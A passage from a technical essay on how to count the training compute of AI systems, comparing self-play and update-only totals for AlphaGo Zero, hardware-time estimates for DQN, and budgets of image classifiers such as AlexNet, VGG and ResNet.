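| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1,600 | 1.09 | 3 | 487 |

*Pgx* (2023) presents fast game simulators and tests them by training small networks with a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. This version runs 32 simulations per move, which reduces the ratio of self-play to training operations to about 11, even though it trains on each position only once. Self-play still accounts for more than 90 per cent of the network's arithmetic.

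Search accounts for the large number of operations, and self-play without it takes much less compute. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go program that learns from its own games but does no search during training. Its replay memory also spreads the compute used for each decision over later updates. After five months on seven GPUs, QZero reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo's. It is not a substitute for AlphaGo Zero, which won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

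### What the self-play total leaves out

The figure of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP is less precise than the one for learning. DeepMind reports the number of updates and the batch size, but the average game length of 200 moves is an assumption. Using 150 moves, which the *Dota 2* paper gives as typical for Go, would lower the self-play total to 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games to save computation, but played a tenth of its games to the end to check that it was not resigning too early. The rules allowed up to 722 moves, though, and games between the nearly random players at the start of training may have been long.

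Three features of the search reduce the number of forward passes. The program scores finished games by the rules, so simulations that reach the end of a game need no pass. The 40-day version also had a transposition table, which lets the program reuse results when a different order of moves leads to the same position. After each move, the program keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant, which reduces the number of new passes if the 1,600 simulations include visits carried over from the previous move. Silver and colleagues do not report how many passes these features avoided, so 1,600 passes per move is best treated as an upper limit.

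Matches between networks add to the total. After every 1,000 updates, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent. With 3.1 million updates, there were about 3,100 of these matches, or 1.24 million games. At 200 moves each, the games took another 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 4 per cent of the self-play total and about 21 times the compute used for all the updates.

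The 40-day run started from random weights, so none of its 29 million games used the smaller 3-day network, and the sum needs no correction for an early phase that used less compute. But DeepMind used the 3-day network to tune the search settings for the longer run. Producing that network took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, mostly for its 4.9 million games, and including it would raise the total by 8 per cent.

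These corrections could plausibly change the self-play figure by a factor of two. None of them brings it anywhere near the learning figure.

### Epoch AI's two figures

Epoch AI's 2026 listing gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which matches the learning updates alone if the network has 40 full residual blocks. Earlier copies of Epoch AI's dataset reportedly gave about 3.4 × 10²³, within about 10 per cent of the self-play total above. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* is consistent with the older figure, because it lists AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a close relative that also learned from human games, as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The 2026 figure is about 1/150 of that threshold.

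Epoch AI most likely stopped counting self-play. The old figure is about 520 times the new one, close to the ratio of 487. This is an inference, since Epoch AI's general documentation gives no reason for the change and sets no rule for self-play. Applying its formula for supervised training to AlphaGo Zero gives the updates-only figure, so Epoch AI may have excluded self-play deliberately or as a side effect of using that formula.

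The listing's figure for AlphaZero, 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, also seems to cover only the updates. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned from self-play with search, and the games for the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero took about 230 times that many operations. The entry for OpenAI Five, 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, is converted from the 770 petaflop/s-days used for optimisation.

Counting the operations spent producing experience changes the ranking of these systems as well as their totals. If only updates are counted, OpenAI Five used about 100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the passes that chose actions are also counted, OpenAI Five used about 8.9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of AlphaGo Zero's 3.1 × 10²³. OpenAI's claim that compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero also depends on counting self-play.

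This difference is too large for Epoch AI's confidence grades to cover. Even the loosest grade, "Speculative", allows an error of only about a factor of 30 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's description of the database. An estimate of the compute used for updates can be accurate to within a few per cent and still be wrong by a factor of 500 as an estimate of the total compute.

DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database with about 21,000 entries, has separate fields for training, fine-tuning and post-training compute, but none for compute spent on producing experience. Only a free-text field, such as the notes on training compute, can show whether an entry's total includes self-play. Anyone who downloads the numbers without the notes will mix totals that include self-play with totals that don't.

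### Which operations count as training

The case for counting all the operations, including the search, is that AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own training data. Nobody could produce the trained network with only 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 0.2 per cent of the computation required. The search is also part of how the network learns, because it usually chooses much stronger moves than the network alone would, and training consists largely of teaching the network to imitate those choices.

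The case for counting only gradient updates is based on a comparison with supervised learning. A compute estimate for an image classifier leaves out the cameras, photographers and people who labelled the images. If the aim is to compare how much computation different systems used to adjust their weights, it seems inconsistent to count the work of producing AlphaGo Zero's data but not AlexNet's.

DeepMind's experiments give this argument some force. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games between human experts, and the self-taught player defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. An update takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the position comes from a human game or from self-play. Counting only updates therefore treats the two networks alike and allows a comparison of what each learned from the same amount of training. If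 the operations spent generating the games are also counted, the self-taught network used hundreds of times as much compute per position, because the FLOP count leaves out the human players' thinking.

Operation counts also don't show how much of the compute used to produce stored games should count toward each network trained on them. To compare network designs, DeepMind trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run. Producing those games took about 10²² FLOP, at 200 moves each. One could count the full amount toward each network, since none could have learned without the games, or divide it by four, or treat the games as a given dataset and count nothing.

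The total also depends on when the count starts. OpenAI repeatedly changed OpenAI Five's network and carried over the old weights, a practice it called surgery. The 770 petaflop/s-days therefore include months of training on older versions of the game, but exclude any compute used before OpenAI last started from scratch. OpenAI later trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment, and it reached OpenAI Five's level of skill with 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days. Counting only updates, producing OpenAI Five took about five times as much compute as reproducing its skill.

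The larger total is the right measure of the resources needed to train AlphaGo Zero. The updates-only figure covers only learning from an existing dataset and should be labeled that way. The ratio between the two depends on just three published or easily estimated numbers, so there is little reason to give one total without the other.

### How recent papers count

Researchers who study reinforcement learning itself generally include the operations spent acting. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) counts the passes used for both acting and learning, and treats the total as proportional to the size of the network times the number of interactions, because each interaction requires a roughly fixed number of passes of both kinds. In the paper's experiments with a one-against-one version of Dota 2, the program learned from each interaction once,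 so with a *k* of 3, acting would account for a quarter of the total.

Their main formula leaves out the compute needed to run the environment. The omission can affect the conclusion, because Hilton and colleagues look for the best size of network for a given budget. If *N* is the size of the network, *E* the number of interactions and *c* the cost of simulating one interaction, in the same units as *N*, the full cost is proportional to

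$$E\,(N + c)$$

instead of *E* × *N*. Leaving out *c* makes small networks look cheaper than they are. Hilton and colleagues' Dota networks ranged from 8 to 4,096 units wide, while the work of simulating the game stayed the same. Including simulation would therefore shift the best choice towards larger networks that need fewer interactions.

Language models have made this kind of accounting common again, since many now learn by reinforcement from answers that they generate themselves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with up to a billion weights on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to improve them on chess puzzles. For a model with *N* weights that processes *T* tokens during reinforcement learning, they add three terms:

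| Step | FLOP | Forward equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 2*NT* | 1 |
| Running a reference model on them | 2*NT* | 1 |
| Updating the weights | 6*NT* | 3 |
| Total | 10*NT* | 5 |

The reference model is a fixed copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point. Running it adds a forward pass but no backward pass, as with DQN's target pass. Without a reference model, the total falls to 8*NT*.

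*T* includes the tokens in both the puzzle and the answer. The model gives eight answers to each puzzle, so the formula counts the puzzle's tokens eight times. A program that processed the puzzle once and reused the result for all eight answers would use less compute for generation than the formula estimates.

Shen and colleagues use these totals to study how a fixed compute budget should be split between pretraining on existing games and reinforcement learning. In the best runs of their 20-million-weight model, reinforcement learning's share of compute rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. If they had counted only the weight updates, these shares would have been about 3 and 22 per cent.

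## Checking the count against hardware time

A second way to estimate training compute requires no details of the network. It multiplies the length of a run by the speed of the chips:

total = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × training time × utilisation

Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, the rate it would reach if all its arithmetic units worked without pause. Papers seldom report utilisation, the share of that peak that a run achieves, so OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent for graphics processors (GPUs) and 17 per cent for ordinary processors (CPUs).

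Estimates from hardware time are close to the operation counts for large supervised networks, but about 30 to 40 times too high for DQN, because the agent used only about 1 per cent of its GPU's peak speed.

### Where the two methods agree

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second). At 33 per cent utilisation that gives

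2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

For the image classifier AlexNet, OpenAI estimated 0.0058 petaflop/s-days from hardware time and 0.0054 from the operation count. For VGG, a deeper image classifier, it published 0.12 and 0.098. But the factors it lists for VGG's hardware time (four GPUs, 15 days, 5.1 TFLOP/s each, 33% utilization) multiply to 0.10, so the two methods agree more closely than the published figures do.

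OpenAI published both calculations for five systems. The table gives both in petaflop/s-days, recomputed from the listed factors. The last column is the operation count divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed.

| System | Hardware time | Operation count | Utilisation assumed | Utilisation implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0057 | 0.0056 | 33% | 32% |
| VGG | 0.10 | 0.099 | 33% | 32% |
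| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.092 | 0.13 | 33% | 46% |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 50% | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search (12,800 small image classifiers) | 31 | 22 | 33% | 24% |

The two figures in each pair differ by a factor of at most 1.4, but two of the matches are weaker than they look. OpenAI's printed operation count for Seq2Seq is 0.085, but the factors it lists multiply to 0.13, which is further from the hardware figure. For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent, and with the usual 33 per cent the two methods would differ by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI separately compared the methods on a few models and found that they differed by a factor of at most 1.7.

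Direct measurements support the assumption too. Hobbhahn found utilisation between 30 and 75 per cent for most of the image classifiers he tested on a P100, a 2016 GPU. Those figures are for batches of images, and processing one image at a time was much less efficient.

### DQN's running time

According to the 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues, 50,000 updates took roughly 30 minutes, so 5 million took about 50 hours. The paper does not name its GPU. As an illustration, suppose it was a GTX 580, whose peak speed is also the average that Epoch AI suggests for an unnamed GPU of that year:

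1.58 × 10¹² × 180,000 seconds × 0.33 = 9.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

This hardware estimate is 29 times the operation count of 3.3 × 10¹⁵ and 41 times the figure OpenAI published without a hardware estimate.

The program made 28 updates a second at 0.65 billion FLOP each, or 18 GFLOP/s (billion operations per second), so its utilisation was 1.2 per cent of the GTX 580's peak. Each update took 36 milliseconds, but its arithmetic would have taken 0.4 milliseconds at peak speed. The utilisation does not depend on the length of the run, since twice as many updates would have taken twice as long. It therefore does not show whether the 2013 agent made 5 million or 10 million updates.

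The hardware of the 2015 agent is better documented. Mnih and colleagues' A3C paper reports that DQN and its variants trained for 8 to 10 days on Nvidia K40 GPUs. Stooke and Abbeel's 2019 survey also gives about 10 days for 200 million frames, using one GPU and one CPU core to run the game. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015), another DeepMind paper, reports 12 to 14 days. At 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per game, these times correspond to 23 to 41 GFLOP/s, or 0.6 to 1.0 per cent of the K40's peak of 4.2 TFLOP/s.

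Assuming 33 per cent utilisation instead, a 10-day run on a K40 comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 42 times the operation count for one game. This is close to the count for all 49 games, 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a reader who missed that the hardware estimate covers only one game would think the two methods agreed.

### Why utilisation was so low

A GPU has hundreds or thousands of arithmetic units and is fast only when it has enough independent calculations to occupy them all. DQN's layers are small and its batches contain only 32 transitions, so each calculation finishes quickly and the fixed delay of starting the next one takes up much of the time.

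Choosing an action uses the GPU even less efficiently, because the network processes only one state. In a fully connected layer, the GPU has to fetch every weight from memory and uses it only once, whereas with a batch of 32 it uses each fetched weight 32 times. The agent and emulator also have to take turns, since the agent needs a new image to choose its next action and the emulator needs that action to continue.

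Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of DQN's 36 milliseconds, but measurements exist for a related program. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues, 2016) adapted A3C to run on a GPU, using a network with the same layers as the 2013 agent's. Even in the fastest configuration, with 128 agents playing at once, the GPU was active only 56 per cent of the time. An agent waited an average of 108 milliseconds for the network to choose its action, and GPU computation took a tenth of that. The rest was spent assembling the batch and calling the prediction function from Python.

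That 56 per cent is the share of time the GPU was active, which many monitoring tools also call "utilisation", but the formula needs the share of peak arithmetic throughput. The program made 1,361 decisions a second, each requiring the equivalent of about 3.45 forward passes for acting and learning, so it performed about 28 GFLOP/s. That is about 0.5 per cent of a Titan X's peak of 6 TFLOP/s. Using 56 per cent in the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 120.

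Babaeizadeh and colleagues also tried larger networks. Reducing the first layer's stride from 4 to 1 multiplied that layer's arithmetic by about 15. This slowed their CPU program by a factor of 10, but their GPU program by a factor of only 2.6. CPU time therefore followed the operation count fairly closely, while the GPU did most of the extra work with capacity that had been idle.

DQN fits easily on one GPU but is too small to keep it occupied. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming higher utilisation for smaller models, especially if they fit in one chip's memory. That advice is sensible for large networks, where moving data between chips is a bottleneck, but wrong for DQN.

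Waiting still wastes GPU time in newer systems. *EBRL* (2026) describes robot-training programs in which the GPU must wait for every simulator to finish its step before choosing the next actions. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, *TIDE* (2026) reports that 17 to 40 per cent of GPU hours are idle or inefficient, mainly because a few long answers hold up the rest. A loss of that size changes a hardware estimate by less than a factor of two.

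### From ten days to under two hours

If low utilisation explains DQN's long running time, a better program should do the same learning much faster. Stooke and Abbeel's program (*Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) cut some Q-learning runs from 10 days to under 2 hours, using a server with eight P100 GPUs and 40 CPU cores.

Each core ran several copies of the game. The program collected the latest images from all the copies, and the GPU chose all their actions in one batch. The copies formed two groups so that one could play while the GPU chose actions for the other. For learning, Stooke and Abbeel raised the batch size from 32 to 512 for DQN and to 2,048 for Categorical DQN, a variant that predicts the probabilities of possible rewards. They still used each transition eight times on average, so the larger batches meant fewer updates, about 780,000 instead of 12.5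 million for DQN.

The runs needed more arithmetic than the original because Stooke and Abbeel used images of 104 × 80 pixels and padded two of the layers, which raises a forward pass from 9.4 to 15.0 million multiply-adds. The table assumes a peak of 10.6 TFLOP/s for the P100, 18 legal moves and, for Categorical DQN, 51 possible values per move.

| Run of 200 million frames | GPUs | Time | Operation count | Hardware estimate at 33% | Implied utilisation |
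|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, batch of 32 | 1 K40 | 10 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8% |
| DQN, batch of 512 | 1 P100 | 8.3 hours | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 15% |
| DQN, batch of 512 | 8 P100s | 2.6 hours | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6% |
| Categorical DQN, batch of 2,048 | 8 P100s | 1.8 hours | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 9% |

DQN's running time on a single GPU fell by a factor of 29, even though it performed almost two thirds more arithmetic. The P100's rated speed is only about 2.5 times the K40's, so most of the speedup came from keeping the GPU busy.

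Going from one GPU to eight left the operation count unchanged. It cut the elapsed time by more than two thirds but raised the GPU time from 8.3 to 20.8 GPU-hours, and the hardware estimate rose with it. Elapsed time and GPU time are therefore both poor measures of operations for this kind of agent.

DQN learned consistently with batches of up to 512, but at larger sizes Stooke and Abbeel could not find a single learning rate that worked well in all their test games. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) presents a still faster method that processes 200 million frames in about an hour by playing many games in parallel. The method also changes the learning algorithm, so the time alone does not show how much of the gain comes from doing less arithmetic.

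### What a disagreement means

The useful number to calculate is the implied utilisation: the operation count divided by chips × peak speed × time.

Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a higher result means that either the count is too high or the hardware list is incomplete. AlphaGo Zero is an example of an incomplete list. Stooke and Abbeel's survey lists 64 GPUs for its training. If each had a peak of 10 TFLOP/s, the updates in the 40-day run imply a normal utilisation of 28 per cent. Adding self-play raises it to about 14,000 per cent, so the games must have run on other, unlisted machines. Applying the hardware method to the 64 GPUs would have missed nearly all of the compute.

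Utilization of about 20 to 75 per cent is normal for a large supervised network trained in large batches. A result of 1 or 2 per cent is a reason to check whether the count missed operations, for example by leaving out the batch size or the number of epochs. Hobbhahn got less than 4 per cent for two image classifiers and concluded that the profiler had probably miscounted one type of layer.

A small agent that alternates between playing and learning normally runs at 1 per cent of its hardware's peak rate. The implied rate is best compared with those of similar agents. The 2013 DQN, the 2015 DQN and the GPU version of A3C all achieved between about 18 and 41 GFLOP/s, on very different chips. A count is plausible if it implies a rate near that range, but suspicious if it implies 33 per cent of peak.

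Checking against hardware time can lead someone to accept a wrong operation count and reject the correct one. With the usual factor of 3 for training, the faulty convolution formula in Epoch AI's documentation gives 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the 2013 network, more than 60 times the correct count. The faulty count is only 2.3 times the hardware estimate, and it implies a utilisation of 74 per cent, just inside the range that Hobbhahn measured.

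When a paper gives the layers and the schedule, the operation count is the figure to report. Averaging it with the hardware estimate only adds the hardware estimate's error. For the 2013 agent, the geometric mean of the two is more than five times the count. GPU time is still worth reporting separately because it determines what an experiment costs. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) estimates that testing Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, took about 34,200 GPU-hours (57 games, five runs each, five days per run). Needing that much GPU time is a serious obstacle for a small laboratory, even if the GPUs perform little arithmetic.

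Running time can also supply a missing frame count if someone has measured how fast the agent played. Stooke and Abbeel's survey reports about 3,500 frames a second for A3C, so its four-day runs would have covered 1.2 billion frames and used 1.6 to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on the 2015 network. If that speed was for the smaller 2013 network, and the larger one ran more slowly in proportion to its arithmetic, the total is 5 to 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Either way, A3C's four-day runs saved less compute relative to DQN than 200-million-frame runs would have.

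### Confidence bands

Each of the three confidence grades in Epoch AI's database stands for a 90 per cent interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its interval.

| Grade | Error in either direction | Band around 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Speculative | factor of about 30 | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 9 × 10¹⁷ |

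The operation counts for both Atari agents should get the top grade. Even for the 2013 agent, the plausible schedules give totals between 1.4 × 10¹⁵ and 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, within a factor of 3 of the best estimate.

At 33 per cent utilisation, the 2013 hardware estimate falls just inside the "Speculative" band around the count, and the 2015 estimate falls outside it. Yet Epoch AI's guidelines give their top grade, "Confident", to an estimate in which utilisation is the only unknown, because language models typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent. Under that rule, an estimate for a 10-day run on a K40 would be graded "Confident" despite being 42 times too high. A utilisation of 1 per cent, in line with similar agents, gives 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is within a third of the count.

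## Comparing the budgets with supervised image classifiers

Training AlexNet took about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 150 times the count for DQN, the 2013 Atari agent. DQN probably trained on more samples, so the gap comes from AlexNet's larger network, which takes about 250 times as much arithmetic per forward pass.

### The vision totals

AlexNet and its successors learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes. For AlexNet, OpenAI used 1.2 million images, 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-adds per forward pass:

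1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 = 4.86 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI printed 4.7 × 10¹⁷, which corresponds to 0.725 billion multiply-adds, so it probably rounded that factor only when writing out the sum.

The next two classifiers are VGG, from Oxford, and ResNet, from Microsoft. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, trained VGG with 370,000 updates of 256 images each, or 94.7 million images counting repeats. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, count 15.3 billion multiply-adds in a forward pass of the 16-layer VGG and 19.6 billion in one of the 19-layer VGG. Their 152-layer ResNet needs 11.3 billion, and they trained it with up to 600,000 updates of 256 images each, or 153.6 million images counting repeats.

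| System | Multiply-adds per forward pass | Samples processed | Training compute with *k* = 3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 | 2.97 million | 160 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| DQN, 2015, one game | 9.35 million | 400 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| AlexNet | 750 million | 108 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG, 16 layers | 15.3 billion | 95 million | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| VGG, 19 layers | 19.6 billion | 95 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
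| ResNet, 152 layers | 11.3 billion | 154 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

OpenAI estimates that training VGG took 8.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, using 16 billion multiply-adds per image and slightly too few images. For ResNet, it multiplies 1.2 million images by 128 epochs. The full training set has 1.28 million images, which makes the schedule 120 epochs, but the product is 153.6 million either way. Kaiming He and colleagues use "FLOPs" to mean multiply-adds, so their figure of 11.3 billion must be doubled to count multiplications and additions separately.

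The factor of 3 is more accurate for these networks than for DQN. Skipping the input gradients in the first layer saves more than half a forward pass in the 2013 agent, but it saves little in VGG and ResNet, because the first layer accounts for only 0.6 per cent of VGG's operations and 1 per cent of ResNet's.

Epoch AI lists the 16-layer VGG at 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the larger 19-layer version at 1.1 × 10¹⁹. The 19-layer figure matches the operation count. The 16-layer figure looks like it was estimated from hardware and training time. Simonyan and Zisserman report two to three weeks on four Titan Black GPUs, and three weeks at 33 per cent utilisation comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If that is where the figure comes from, the smaller network ranks higher only because the listing mixes two methods.

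The VGG totals also leave out an earlier training run. Simonyan and Zisserman found that the deeper networks could stall if they started from random weights, so they first trained an 11-layer version and copied some of its layers into them. That version needs about 7.6 billion multiply-adds per image, so it would add about 50% to the 16-layer total if it was trained for the full schedule. They later found a way to choose the random weights that made this step unnecessary.

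### Network size and number of samples

The ratio between two training budgets is the product of three ratios, one for each factor in the formula. The table divides AlexNet's figures by DQN's, using the full *k* for each agent (3.45 and 3.65).

| AlexNet's figure divided by that of | DQN, 2013 | DQN, 2015, one game |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per forward pass | 253 | 80 |
| Samples processed | 0.68 | 0.27 |
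| Forward equivalents per sample | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Training compute | 149 | 18 |

Using OpenAI's assumptions of a three-channel input for the 2013 agent and a factor of 3 for both systems, AlexNet's forward pass takes about 290 times as much compute as the agent's, and its training takes about 200 times as much. Correcting only the channel count lowers the training ratio to 170.

The uncertainty about DQN's schedule affects this comparison more than either correction does. With 2.5 million updates, the 2013 agent would have processed 80 million samples, fewer than AlexNet, and the gap would be about 300-fold. With 10 million updates, it would have processed 320 million, and the gap would be 74-fold. Network size is by far the largest factor in both cases.

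Differences in training compute among the classifiers also come mainly from the size of the forward pass. AlexNet, both VGGs, ResNet and the 2013 DQN processed between 95 and 160 million samples, but their forward passes differ in compute by a factor of up to 6,600. From AlexNet to ResNet, training compute rose about 21-fold because the forward pass became 15 times larger and the training schedule 1.4 times longer.

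Training the 2015 agent on one game took about a twentieth of AlexNet's compute, although it involved processing almost four times as many samples. All 49 games together took nearly three times as much compute as AlexNet, but less than a seventh of what the 152-layer ResNet took.

The gap is much smaller in GPU time, about a factor of five, because DQN left most of its GPU idle. AlexNet trained for about 264 GPU-hours (two cards for five and a half days), while 5 million DQN updates took about 50.

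### Why the classifiers are so much larger

Input size explains part of the difference between the budgets. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the area of the image, and an ImageNet classifier typically receives a 224 × 224 colour image, which has about seven times as many pixels as DQN's 84 × 84 screen.

If the 2013 agent's layers received a 224 × 224 input with four channels, the first layer's output grid would grow from 20 × 20 to 55 × 55 and the second's from 9 × 9 to 26 × 26. A forward pass would take 23.5 million multiply-adds instead of 2.97 million. Input size accounts directly for a factor of about 8 in the 253-fold difference. The remaining factor of 32 comes from AlexNet's additional layers and filters.

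A larger image also leaves room for more layers. DQN reduces its grid to 9 × 9 in two convolutions, while Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG networks go from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7 over at least eight convolutional layers. VGG's convolutions use a stride of 1, so each filter in the first layer is applied at 50,176 positions, compared with 400 in DQN's first layer. The second layer of the 16-layer version alone takes 1.85 billion multiply-adds, more than 600 times as many as all of DQN.

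Small images don't guarantee a small network, though. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 50,000 training images of only 32 × 32 pixels, so each colour image has 3,072 numbers, about a ninth as many as DQN's input. He and colleagues trained several ResNets on it, with 64,000 updates of 128 images. From the layer sizes they give, the totals are:

| System | Numbers in the input | Multiply-adds per forward pass | Samples | Training compute with *k* = 3 (FLOP) |
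|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 40.6 million | 8.2 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| DQN, 2013 | 28,224 | 2.97 million | 160 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 253 million | 8.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The 20-layer network needs 14 times as many multiply-adds per pass as DQN despite its smaller input, mainly because its first seven layers all keep the full 32 × 32 grid. Its total is close to DQN's only because it processed a twentieth as many samples. So DQN's forward pass is small partly because DeepMind chose few layers and large strides. DeepMind had a good reason to do that, since DQN has to run the network for every move and again for every replayed transition.

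### Smaller vision runs and TD-Gammon

AlexNet was exceptionally large for its time, and the 2013 DQN looks less unusual beside ordinary experiments of the period. These figures come from Epoch AI's 2026 listing:

| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | May 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| Adam, CIFAR-10 | December 2014 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| DQN | December 2013 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | June 2012 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
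| Dropout, MNIST | June 2012 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Visualizing CNNs | November 2013 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |

*Adam* (2014) introduced the optimiser of that name and tested it on CIFAR-10, among other tasks. DQN took about 4.5 times as much compute as the CIFAR-10 run. OpenAI's upper bound for *Adam* was 0.0007 petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 100 times Epoch AI's figure. The two are compatible because OpenAI deliberately made high assumptions where information was missing.

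Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. The dropout run on CIFAR-10 used 1.5 times as much compute as DQN, and the run on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, used about twice as much as DQN. DQN's training compute was therefore normal for a research experiment on small images.

The last row is a large vision run from a month before DQN. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports training a relative of AlexNet for 70 epochs, which took 12 days on one GTX 580. OpenAI used that running time to estimate 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Spread over 91 million images, this implies 0.97 billion multiply-adds per forward pass. That is plausible because the network replaced some of AlexNet's sparse connections with dense ones, so it should need more than AlexNet's 0.75 billion.

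TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's program at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself, using a network with one hidden layer. DQN took about 160 times as much compute, which puts it roughly midway between TD-Gammon and AlexNet on a logarithmic scale. TD-Gammon and DQN are more than 21 years apart, which works out to a doubling of compute about every three years.

That ratio may be too high. As Mnih and colleagues note, TD-Gammon estimated the value of positions rather than of moves. To choose a move from such estimates, a program runs the network on the position each legal move would produce. With 20 legal moves, that takes 20 forward passes per turn, compared with the equivalent of about 3 for a simple update. Epoch AI's listing does not show whether 1.8 × 10¹³ includes those passes. If it covers only the updates, the total could be several times higher.

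### Why the totals do not measure difficulty

AlexNet distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object, while each Atari network plays one game with at most 18 moves. A Breakout score and an error rate on photographs have no common scale, so we can't compare how much compute each system would have needed for equally good results. The 150-fold difference in training compute therefore doesn't mean that Atari games are 150 times easier than ImageNet.

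Compute does not determine performance even on a single task. Kaiming He and colleagues trained two 34-layer networks that were identical except that one had shortcut connections, which carry each block's input past its layers. The shortcuts add almost no arithmetic, and both networks followed the same training schedule, so they used nearly equal training compute. The plain network misclassified 28.5 per cent of the test images, and the one with shortcuts misclassified 25.0 per cent.

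The two kinds of training also use different kinds of samples. Consecutive Atari states share three of their four images, so a million stored transitions contain much less variety than a million photographs. Drawing randomly from the replay memory breaks the correlation between consecutive updates, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, but it adds no new information. ImageNet classifiers repeat their images more often than DQN repeats its transitions, but VGG and ResNet crop each image differently every time and sometimes mirror it. It isn't obvious which system learned more from each sample.

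Neither count includes human labour. This omission matters more for the classifiers, which needed more than a million labelled photographs. Mnih and colleagues contrast such labels with the reward in reinforcement learning, which is often sparse and noisy and can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. DQN needed no labels for individual screens, but it depended on scoring systems written by the games' programmers.

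The count for DQN also excludes the emulator's arithmetic, which is negligible for Atari. For a modern game or a physics simulator, leaving out this arithmetic could reverse a comparison with a classifier.

### Did compute grow 300,000-fold?

OpenAI's claim of 300,000-fold growth also compares an image classifier, AlexNet, with a game-playing agent, AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's appendix does not show the calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the agent's total as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about 340,000 times OpenAI's figure of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, so OpenAI probably based its claim on this total.

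| What the AlphaGo Zero figure covers | FLOP | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and updates, 200 moves a game | 3.1 × 10²³ | 640,000 |
| Self-play and updates, 150 moves a game | 2.3 × 10²³ | 480,000 |
| Carey's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days | 1.6 × 10²³ | 330,000 |
| The three-day version, with self-play | 2.5 × 10²² | 51,000 |
| Updates only, operation count | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 1,300 |
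| Epoch AI's 2026 figure | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1,400 |

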